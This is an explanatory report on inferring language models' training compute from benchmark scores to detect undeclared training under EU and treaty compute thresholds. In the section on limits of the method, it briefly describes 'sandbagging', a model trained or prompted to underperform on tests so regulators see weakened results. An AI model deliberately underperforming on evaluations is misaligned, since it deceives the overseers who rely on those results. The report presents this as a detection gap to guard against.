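# How far language models trained with equal compute differ in capability, and where to set a threshold for suspecting undeclared training

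## Inferring training compute from a model's benchmark scores

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To train one, a developer has computers process a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, until the predictions improve. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test questions. The relation is regular enough that researchers use it to estimate a model's training compute from its scores.

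Estimating training compute from benchmark scores could help regulators check the compute that developers declare. EU law and several proposed treaties attach duties or prohibitions to models above a certain training compute, but regulators mostly learn the figure from the developer, who can underreport it or leave out a training run altogether. When a model scores far above what its declared compute would predict, the developer may have done undeclared training, or it may have used its compute more efficiently than most. The more models trained with equal compute differ in capability, the less strongly a high score suggests undeclared training.

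### Counting operations, and why the law counts them

For most current language models a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or word fragment. During training, predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared that figure with a detailed count that includes the extra computation for long passages of text, which came to 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters go into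 the formula.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed achieved in practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, uses it to estimate the training compute of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020. Some 2,500 chip-days at a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, with an assumed 30% utilisation, come to 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that when both methods can be used, their estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Even an honest declaration is therefore uncertain by roughly that much.

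Lawmakers chose training compute because it correlates with capability and cost, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because outsiders can check it without seeing how the model works. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold. In April, a few months before the rules were due to become enforceable, Bertuzzi (2026) warned in the legal news service MLex that the threshold risked being outdated, with tens of models expected to pass it in the coming months.

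All those duties hang on one reported number, and a developer slightly above the line avoids them by reporting slightly below it.

### From a score to a quantity of compute

Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. On a multiple-choice test, they start near the level of random guessing, rise steeply, then flatten toward 100% as the unsolved questions run out. The lower part of this curve is visible on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models below 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing, while above that level accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

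Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 openly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in several sizes with much the same recipe. Within a family, a combined measure of general capability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The lines differed between families because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently than others. This difference is the main difficulty in inferring a model's compute from its score. The S-shaped relationship between compute and benchmark scores has held up in newer work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to the near-best scores that models reach after all their training, at each level of initial training compute.

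Distances along an S-curve are awkward to compare, since ten points in the middle take far less extra compute than ten points near the top. The logit, or log-odds, transformation straightens the curve. If y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, then

logit(y) = ln( y / (1 − y) )

where the fraction in brackets is the odds of a correct answer. A score of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 75% becomes 1.10 and 95% becomes 2.94. Researchers often rescale the scores beforehand so that random guessing counts as zero. On the logit scale the S turns into a straight line, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that amount from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge,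 a tenfold increase added 0.79, with the developer and the period of release held fixed.

The fitted line is the baseline, the score expected at each level of training compute. A model's residual is how far its score lies above or below the baseline. Dividing the residual by the slope of the line converts it to a compute-equivalent, the factor by which compute would have to increase for an average model to reach the same score.

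To illustrate the steps, suppose a developer declares that a model has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose also that the baseline predicts a score of 40% at that compute and the model scores 60%, both after correcting for guessing. The slope comes from Mertens and colleagues; the other inputs are unsourced assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
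| Declared compute | 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion | 3×10^24 FLOP |
| Expected score, as a logit | ln(0.40 / 0.60) | −0.405 |
| Actual score, as a logit | ln(0.60 / 0.40) | +0.405 |
| Residual | 0.405 − (−0.405) | 0.81 |
| Residual in factors of ten | 0.81 / 0.79 | 1.025 |
| Compute-equivalent | 10^1.025 | 10.6 |
| Compute that the score implies | 10.6 × 3×10^24 | 3.2×10^25 FLOP |

The declared compute, 3×10^24 FLOP, is about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, while the compute implied by the benchmark scores, 3.2×10^25 FLOP, is about three times the threshold. From this calculation alone, a regulator cannot tell whether the developer used about ten times the compute it declared or needed only about a tenth of what an average developer would need to reach the same scores.

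This inference is also fragile because it depends on where the scores fall on the benchmark's scale and on the slope. A 20-point gap corresponds to a factor of 10.6 in compute between 40% and 60%, but about 217 between 75% and 95%. Measuring the invented model's score as 62% instead of 60% would change its compute-equivalent by a factor of 1.3, whereas the same two-point error upwards for a model at 95% would change it by a factor of 4.7. A benchmark is therefore close to useless for inferring compute if the leading models have nearly solved it or still score near chance. If the slope were 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.79, the invented model's compute-equivalent would drop from 10.6 to 6.5.

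The choice of reference family also matters. Ruan and colleagues used an early form of the compute-equivalent, the compute a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match a given model. This works well for putting models on a common scale, but it would be a poor test for undeclared compute. Llama 2 is old and inefficient, so almost any good recent model would appear to have used more compute than its developer declared.

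### How the estimate performs on models of known size

Epoch AI already uses this method, though for record-keeping rather than enforcement. It keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and some of their developers publish too little for it to calculate the compute directly. To estimate compute for those models, Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches each of the undisclosed model's scores and takes the median.

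The researchers tested the procedure by leaving out models whose training compute was known and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Most errors of this size would be harmless in a database, but they matter more near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5×10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

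The factor of 2.2 probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, too. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, which suited its focus on well-funded developers but removed much of the variation. It did not apply the curves to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model whose compute they would have overestimated because training methods had improved. Efficiency varies far more across a wider range of models. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after allowing for who made the models and when.

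### The proposal for EU enforcement

Erben and colleagues (Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla) make the clearest proposal to use the method against non-compliance, in an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The study does not state the Commission's position. They reason that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as compute increases, and that lower error goes with higher benchmark scores, so a regulator can work backward from scores to estimate compute.

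Benchmark scores have two proposed uses. A regulator could check declarations, for example by spot-checking models that developers have reported as clearly below the threshold, and it could look for models that nobody reported. In both cases an outlier, a model "performing unusually well for [its] reported compute", would prompt further investigation, and the regulator could then use its existing powers to demand documents. The method is appealing because anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it, without entering a data centre or asking for trade secrets.

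The proposal does not specify how far above expectation a model must score before an investigation starts, or how often the method would be wrong. It does set a threshold for a related check, treating a more than tenfold difference between a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based compute figures as evidence of non-compliance. Error rates are available for another detection method. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that analysing a data centre's electricity use catches at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, in simulation and when the operator is not trying to hide them. The Joint Research Centre study does not yet support a comparable claim about benchmark scores. One reason, which the study acknowledges, is that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any single task.

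Such a statement needs four terms. The threshold is the residual above which a regulator flags a model for investigation. A threshold of a tenfold compute-equivalent would flag the invented model above, but a twentyfold one would not. A false positive is a flagged model whose developer declared everything correctly. A miss is an undeclared training run whose released model stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses, so the best setting depends on how much harm each error does. The base rate is the share of examined models that come from undeclared training. If it is very low, most flags can fall on honest developers even when each honest developer is unlikely to be flagged.

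### What a high score can and cannot reveal

The method works best when a developer releases a model at full strength but understates the compute used to train it. The extra compute raises the model's scores, and the developer cannot lower them without making the product worse.

Inferring compute from benchmark scores can also pick up training that an accurate declaration would leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team. According to the same article, compute rules typically count only the student's training. A developer could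 therefore train a very large model in secret, distil it into a small one, and declare the small one's compute accurately, but the small model would still show a large positive residual. The residual would be the same if the teacher were fully declared or were another company's public model. Distillation is common at the leading companies, so many such flags would not point to undeclared training.

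Later stages of training can also raise scores by more than their compute would suggest. OpenAI's o1, in its high-effort setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's initial training compute. At the 12 points per tenfold increase in compute that Denain measured on the same benchmark, a 29-point gain would correspond to more than 200 times the compute. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when answering, which uses no training compute. Any baseline fitted to models without reasoning training would have flagged o1, even though OpenAI had done nothing wrong.

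Some violations can't be detected from benchmark scores. A model that its developer never releases has no public scores, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a violator might keep a system in-house, for instance to speed up its own AI research. A developer can also release a weakened version. Erben and colleagues discuss "sandbagging", in which a developer trains or prompts a model to do badly on tests, and note that the version a regulator evaluates may not be the one customers get. Weakening a model on all tasks loses the developer business, but weakening it only on well-known benchmarks loses very little, which is a good reason to test with questions that no developer has seen.

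Inefficient training also hides undeclared compute. Suppose a developer's models usually perform like average models trained with a fifth of the compute. If the developer secretly uses ten times the compute it declares, its next model will perform like an average model trained with only twice the declared amount, which is well within ordinary variation. The method is therefore better at catching skilled developers than less skilled ones, but skilled developers are also the most likely to exceed the baseline even when their declarations are accurate.

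### A gap in the treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements on AI hardly mention inferring training compute from a model's capabilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight such proposals, and none of its categories covers this kind of inference. The proposals rely on inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices on or beside the chips, cryptographic proofs of training and re-running declared workloads to check that known facilities comply. They rely on export controls, production tracking and registries of chip locations to control new chips. To find hidden facilities, they list satellite and aerial surveillance, power monitoring, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers.

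The survey covers agreements that work by controlling hardware, and it merges similar measures, so it could have left out a minor mention of inferring compute from benchmark scores. Two of the eight proposals suggest it did not. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification and fifteen supplementary mechanisms, none of which uses this inference. The closest is a search of open sources for the economic, scientific or military effects of a forbidden system. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give model evaluations a large role in helping states establish what a model can do, but do not consider how much compute the model must have taken to train.

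The omission matters most for small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect an unconcealed site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), but that detection gets much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s, each running for 90 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, could perform about 3×10^24 operations. That is about three times the 10^24 FLOP threshold of the strictest ban among the eight proposals. Benchmark scores don't depend on the size of the facility, so they could in principle reveal training that a satellite cannot detect. However, this method requires a released model to test, and a state secretly breaking a treaty has much less reason to release its model than a company that has to sell one.

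## Controlled experiments with models of equal compute

A model can score well above the baseline without any undeclared training. To measure the effect of other factors separately, researchers train several models with equal compute, vary one factor and compare the scores. The factors they have varied include the random starting point of training, the training text, and the amount of practice in the style of the test. Changing the random starting point barely affects scores on most benchmarks, but practice in the style of the test can affect them as much as a twentyfold increase in compute.

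### Random seeds

Training begins from random parameter values, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seeds. Each copy learned from 210 billion tokens, or about 9×10^21 FLOP. The full study covered 13 benchmarks and more than 280 models, counting versions saved partway through training. Five of the benchmarks show the pattern:

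| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 95% margin from the number of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.9 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | ±0.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | ±2.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | ±4.0 |
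| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | ±8.3 |

COPA was the only one of the 13 tests on which the seed moved scores by more than about one point. A short test usually adds more uncertainty than the seed does. If a model scores near 50% on a test with 100 questions and no multiple-choice options, the slope of 0.79 from Mertens and colleagues implies a 95% margin of about a factor of three in compute-equivalent in either direction. With 14,000 questions, the margin is a factor of 1.1.

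Seeds can matter somewhat more in smaller models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models three times each, changing both the starting values and the order of the data, and found standard deviations of up to two points. By the same slope, two points near the middle of the scale on a four-option test correspond to a factor of about 1.4 in compute. A model would have to score more than seven standard deviations above average to cross a tenfold threshold through its seed alone.

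That calculation assumes that scores cluster around a single average, which isn't always true. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on longer sums than any in their training data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model could do the longer sums. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could have seen a sudden jump.

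Scores also split into two clusters on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset its last layers at random 80 times, and retrained each version on news text mixed with practice questions. When practice questions made up 10% of the mix, one cluster scored near zero because the models had never learned to give a valid answer, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Versions of the larger Qwen2.5 1.5B all scored around that level or above it. Resetting a few layers only approximates training from scratch, but the result suggests that two honestly declared models with the same recipe and compute could be 25 points apart on a test that models of their size are just beginning to master.

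### Noise and signal in a benchmark

Scores also vary during a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints (versions saved at regular intervals during training). They also trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across either set of ten also tended to vary more between late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). One training run is therefore enough to estimate how noisy a benchmark is.

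Their framework compares two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

At one billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio was 27.9 on the trivia test TriviaQA, 9.8 on MMLU and 6.6 on ARC Challenge, but only 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.2, the gap between the best and worst models is hardly larger than the variation in a single model's score. Noisier benchmarks also gave larger errors (R² of 0.43) when Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models. A baseline extended to models larger than those it was fitted on would also have larger errors on noisier benchmarks.

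An evaluator can avoid some of the noise by measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. This raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.9 to 88.6 on a harder mathematics test. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer.

A regulator needs benchmarks on which scores rise steeply with compute and differ little between models trained with the same amount. It can't choose them by the highest ratios alone, because Heineman and colleagues designed the measure for developers deciding between training corpora. The measure's "signal" is the difference between models of similar compute, which makes it harder to infer compute from scores.

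### Training data

The choice of training text makes a larger difference than the seed. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), assembled 25 corpora from public sources. Some were well-known collections of web pages, and others were variants that removed code or Reddit posts, mixed two collections, or kept only the documents that a quality filter rated highly. They trained models of 14 sizes on every corpus, with the same architecture and settings at each size. The largest models had about 1.2 billion parameters and each learned from 100 billion tokens, which took 7×10^20 FLOP per model.

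Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, reanalysed the scores of those largest models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The best corpus beat the worst by 7.6 points on the average of all ten. When Viola picked the best and worst corpus separately for each benchmark, the average gap rose to 12.1 points, because different corpora suit different tests. Averaging over many benchmarks removes part of the difference that comes from data, but leaves most of it.

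A corpus that produces better small models also tends to produce better large ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora using 150-million-parameter models, which took about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest models, and correctly predicted the winner at the largest size in about 80% of pairwise comparisons. A developer with an unusually good corpus is therefore likely to beat the baseline repeatedly. A regulator could allow for that advantage if it has reliable compute figures for the developer's earlier models.

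Benchmark points alone don't show how much compute an improvement is worth, but *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, measured this directly on the same ten benchmarks. The experimenters paired model recipes (architecture and training method) from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same years, and found how much compute each combination needed to match a reference score. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

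The experiment measured progress over time, but all of these corpora are now public, so two developers with equal compute could be more than a factor of ten apart just by choosing different ones. The gap should usually be smaller in practice, since few developers would choose a 2019 corpus today.

The factor of 12 also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile did much worse than those trained on the older 2019 corpus, possibly because the Pile's scientific papers, code and legal opinions help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Some data may look better only because it resembles the test more closely.

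### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied that resemblance in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of a benchmark when preparing the training data, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises in the same style. They consider this acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating.

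They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. None had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices of this kind in their technical reports, and fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

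Here C is training compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The point c is where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with equal compute. The advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, meaning that they gave it a short extra round of training, using identical data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The advantage of the newer models disappeared:

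| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before fine-tuning (points) | Difference after identical fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The last two rows help to rule out that newer models had memorised test questions. In their usual form, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag don't list the possible answers; the evaluator checks which answer text is most likely to follow the question, according to the model. Newer models had no significant advantage in that form, but did better when the researchers listed the answers and asked for a letter. This suggests that the newer models were better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable.

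Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Giving both groups the same further fine-tuning reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each test.

Practice on multiple-choice questions takes almost no compute. Three passes over the data come to about 90 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what a model trained on a trillion tokens has seen. Yet for the older models, going from little practice to a great deal lowered the compute at which MMLU scores rise above guessing from 1.3×10^22 FLOP to 5.6×10^20, a factor of 23. The average advantage of newer models is smaller. It is 7.3 points, which near the middle of a four-option test corresponds to about a threefold increase in compute, at a slope of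 0.79, and a developer could make either gain without hiding anything.

### Fine-tuning every model before testing it

This kind of practice is hard to detect or forbid, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving it to every model. A regulator could fine-tune models of known compute on a common set of exercises and fit the baseline to their scores. It would then fine-tune and test a suspect model in the same way.

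The gain in precision could be large. Among the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.63 before fine-tuning and 0.95 afterwards. For a fixed set of models and a straight-line fit, the spread (the standard deviation of residuals in factors of ten of compute) is proportional to

√((1 − R²) / R²)

which falls from 0.76 to 0.23. Identical fine-tuning therefore cut the spread by a factor of about 3.3. If the same improvement held for the models a regulator examines, and the residuals kept the same shape, it could lower a tenfold threshold to about twofold without producing more false positives. It would probably gain less than that, because part of the improvement came from small models that had been stuck at the level of guessing.

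Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the idea much more widely in a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards (a rise in Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, from 0.52 to 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with training compute. These results are encouraging for a regulator because they suggest that uneven practice was hiding much of the relationship between compute and capability.

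Zhang and colleagues also tried a test that takes less compute, measuring how well each model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. This gave a ranking similar to the one from fine-tuned benchmark scores for models without instruction tuning (τ of 0.78), but the agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ of 0.51). Most commercial products are instruction-tuned, so to use this test a regulator would have to ask the developer for the version from before instruction tuning.

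Fine-tuning a model requires more access than running an ordinary benchmark on it. The regulator needs either the model's parameters or a service for training it, and some commercial providers don't readily offer either. Fine-tuning also requires suitable practice data, which many recent benchmarks lack. These requirements would make checking compute from outside less appealing, though a regulator could fine-tune only the models that an ordinary test had already flagged.

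Identical fine-tuning also does not remove every innocent advantage. It should cancel the advantage of extra practice with a test format, but a model that learned more from a better corpus may stay ahead. How much of the 7.6-point gap between Ai2's corpora would remain is unknown, but finding out would take fairly little compute because Magnusson and colleagues released their models. The benefit of distillation may also remain, and neither fine-tuning study examined distilled models separately.

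### From small models to regulated ones

Most of these experiments used models trained with far less compute than any legal threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 14,000 times the compute of the largest models in *DataDecide*, and a million times the largest budget in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 56-model comparison comes closest to the threshold, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it used existing models, which also differed in architecture and training text.

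It isn't clear whether the differences would grow or shrink in larger models. The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found on MMLU merged in the larger model. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Improvements to architecture could matter more, because many of them are meant to keep very large training runs stable, which hardly benefits a run of 10^19 FLOP.

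Repeating the experiments at full size would take an impractical amount of compute. Magnusson and colleagues used about 820,000 H100-hours. Scaling up their whole design so that its largest models reached 10^25 FLOP would take about 12 billion H100-hours at the same efficiency, or more than a million H100s running for a year.

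## Regressions across hundreds of released models

Controlled experiments isolate one cause at a time, mostly in small models. A regulator also needs to know how much finished models trained with equal compute differ in capability when all these causes vary at once between developers. The usual tool is a regression, which estimates how scores change with one factor while the others stay fixed. The slope of 0.79 and the 41-fold gap in efficiency both come from a regression that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 released models. A regulator should expect a gap wider than 41-fold, because that figure is adjusted for which developer made each model, an adjustment a regulator can't safely make.

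### The data and the equation

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran until March 2025. Hugging Face tested every model on it in the same way, but it left out closed models and several of the largest open ones. Mertens and colleagues filled the gap with 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, although some of those scores are the developers' own. Neither leaderboard lists training tokens, so the researchers collected the counts by hand from release papers and model pages. They then calculated compute from parameters and tokens with the usual formula and fitted

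logit(y) = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is a model's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The slope β₁ is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. The period effect δ is the same for all models released in one of three periods, and it captures methods that spread across the whole field. The developer effect ν is the same for all models from one developer. Whatever remains is ε, the part peculiar to the individual model.

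Ten developers each have their own effect: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, 01.AI and Nvidia. The others fall into three groups by their models' average compute, and the group with the least compute is the reference point, with an effect of zero. To see how the terms add up, suppose Google released a model in the last period with 3×10^24 FLOP, the same compute as the invented model in the earlier example.

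| Term | Published coefficient | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −21.10 | −21.10 |
| Compute | 0.789 per factor of ten | 0.789 × 24.48 = 19.31 |
| Release between July 2024 and March 2025 | 0.692 | 0.69 |
| Developer (Google) | 0.627 | 0.63 |
| Expected score | | −0.47, or 38% |

If the real model scored 50%, a log-odds of zero, its ε would be 0.47.

Period and developer effects convert to factors of compute as residuals do. The last period's effect of 0.692 converts to 10^(0.692/0.789), so a model from that period did as well as one from the first period with 7.5 times the compute. Relative to the small developers, the developer effects range from 2.3 times the compute (DeepSeek) to about 61 times (Microsoft and Nvidia).

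The results stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the three periods with quarters or with a smooth trend over months, and when they tried S-curves that rise faster at one end than at the other. They also let the slope differ between periods and found no statistically significant change. The slope estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.192 and a rough 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.17.

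### How much compute explains

Compute, period and developer together explain 52.6% of the variation in log-odds (an R² of 0.526). The three factors are correlated, since developers with the most compute may also have the best engineers, so there is no single correct way to divide the explained variation among them. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R². Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and the period for 7%. The other 47% is variation between individual models that these factors don't explain.

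Compute explains more of the variation (45%) among the 122 models from the ten named developers, and differences between individual models make up 36%. Small developers release many experimental and narrowly specialized models, so excluding them removes a lot of noise.

Given these shares, compute is hard to infer from a score. A baseline that uses compute and release date, but not the developer, would leave about 61% of the variation in the full sample unexplained.

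Mertens and colleagues nonetheless conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is consistent with a 41-fold difference in efficiency because compute varied far more. By their figures, the best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first. But a regulator checking a declaration compares models with the same declared compute, so that range doesn't help it, and its whole problem is the difference in efficiency.

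### From a 41-fold gap to a spread

The 41-fold gap describes how widely ε varies among the models of the ten named developers. For later calculations, a standard deviation in factors of ten is more useful. Mertens and colleagues don't report one, but it can be calculated from their figures if the residuals follow a bell curve. The 90th percentile is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average and the 10th percentile is 1.28 below it, so the gap between them is 2.56 standard deviations.

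The regression estimates developer effects separately from ε, so differences between developers have to be accounted for separately. The published table gives the ten developer effects in log-odds, and their standard deviation is 0.346, counting each developer once. If these effects are independent of ε, the variances of the two add.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 41-fold gap in factors of ten | log₁₀(41) | 1.61 |
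| Spread within developers | 1.61 / 2.56 | 0.63 |
| Spread between developers | 0.346 / 0.789 | 0.44 |
| Total spread | √(0.63² + 0.44²) | 0.77 |

The later calculations use 0.77. At that value, a model one standard deviation above the baseline performs like an average model with 5.9 times its compute, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41-fold to about 94-fold. Two honestly declared models of equal compute, picked at random, have an even chance of differing by more than a factor of 5.4 in compute-equivalent.

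The calculation assumes a bell curve for convenience, and that assumption matters most where a regulator would set its threshold. Two percentiles are enough to estimate the width of the middle of the distribution, but they provide little information about its ends. If very efficient models are more common than a bell curve implies, a high threshold will flag more honest developers than the calculation predicts.

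The estimated spread within developers also has sampling error. If the 122 models were independent, a 90–10 gap of this size would give a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.73. They aren't fully independent, so the true interval is wider.

The spread also depends on the choice of benchmark. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis for 785 models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose to 186-fold, which by the same method is a spread of 0.89 within developers. They suggest that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Such targeted training raises scores more on a narrow test than on a broad one, so a regulator that relied on a mathematics benchmark would need a higher threshold for the same number of false positives.

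### Why the developer differences go back in

The figure of 0.63 measures how much models vary after accounting for differences in developers' skill, which is enough for an economist who wants to know how much chance there is in model development. If a regulator relied on it, developers that habitually under-report their compute could escape suspicion, because their models' extra capability would be attributed to skill.

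Suppose a developer reports a tenth of its true compute for every model it releases. With the slope unchanged, the fit raises the developer's effect by 0.789 and leaves the residuals of its individual models the same. The developer appears ten times as efficient as it is, and none of its models stands out from the others. The understatement would show only if the developer's reporting changed, such as when it first understated a model's compute after reporting accurately for earlier models.

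Developer effects also hide undeclared teacher models. Mertens and colleagues say a developer effect may include the use of teacher models, along with better data, better fine-tuning and good engineering. If a company distils all its products from a large model that it never declares, the regression attributes the gain to the company's effect, where it looks like skill.

A regulator could safely subtract a developer effect if it had estimated the effect from models whose compute it had confirmed by other means, such as a cloud provider's records. Until then, it has to treat differences between developers as part of the ordinary variation, which weakens its test. It also has to do this for any new developer, because there are no earlier models to estimate the effect from.

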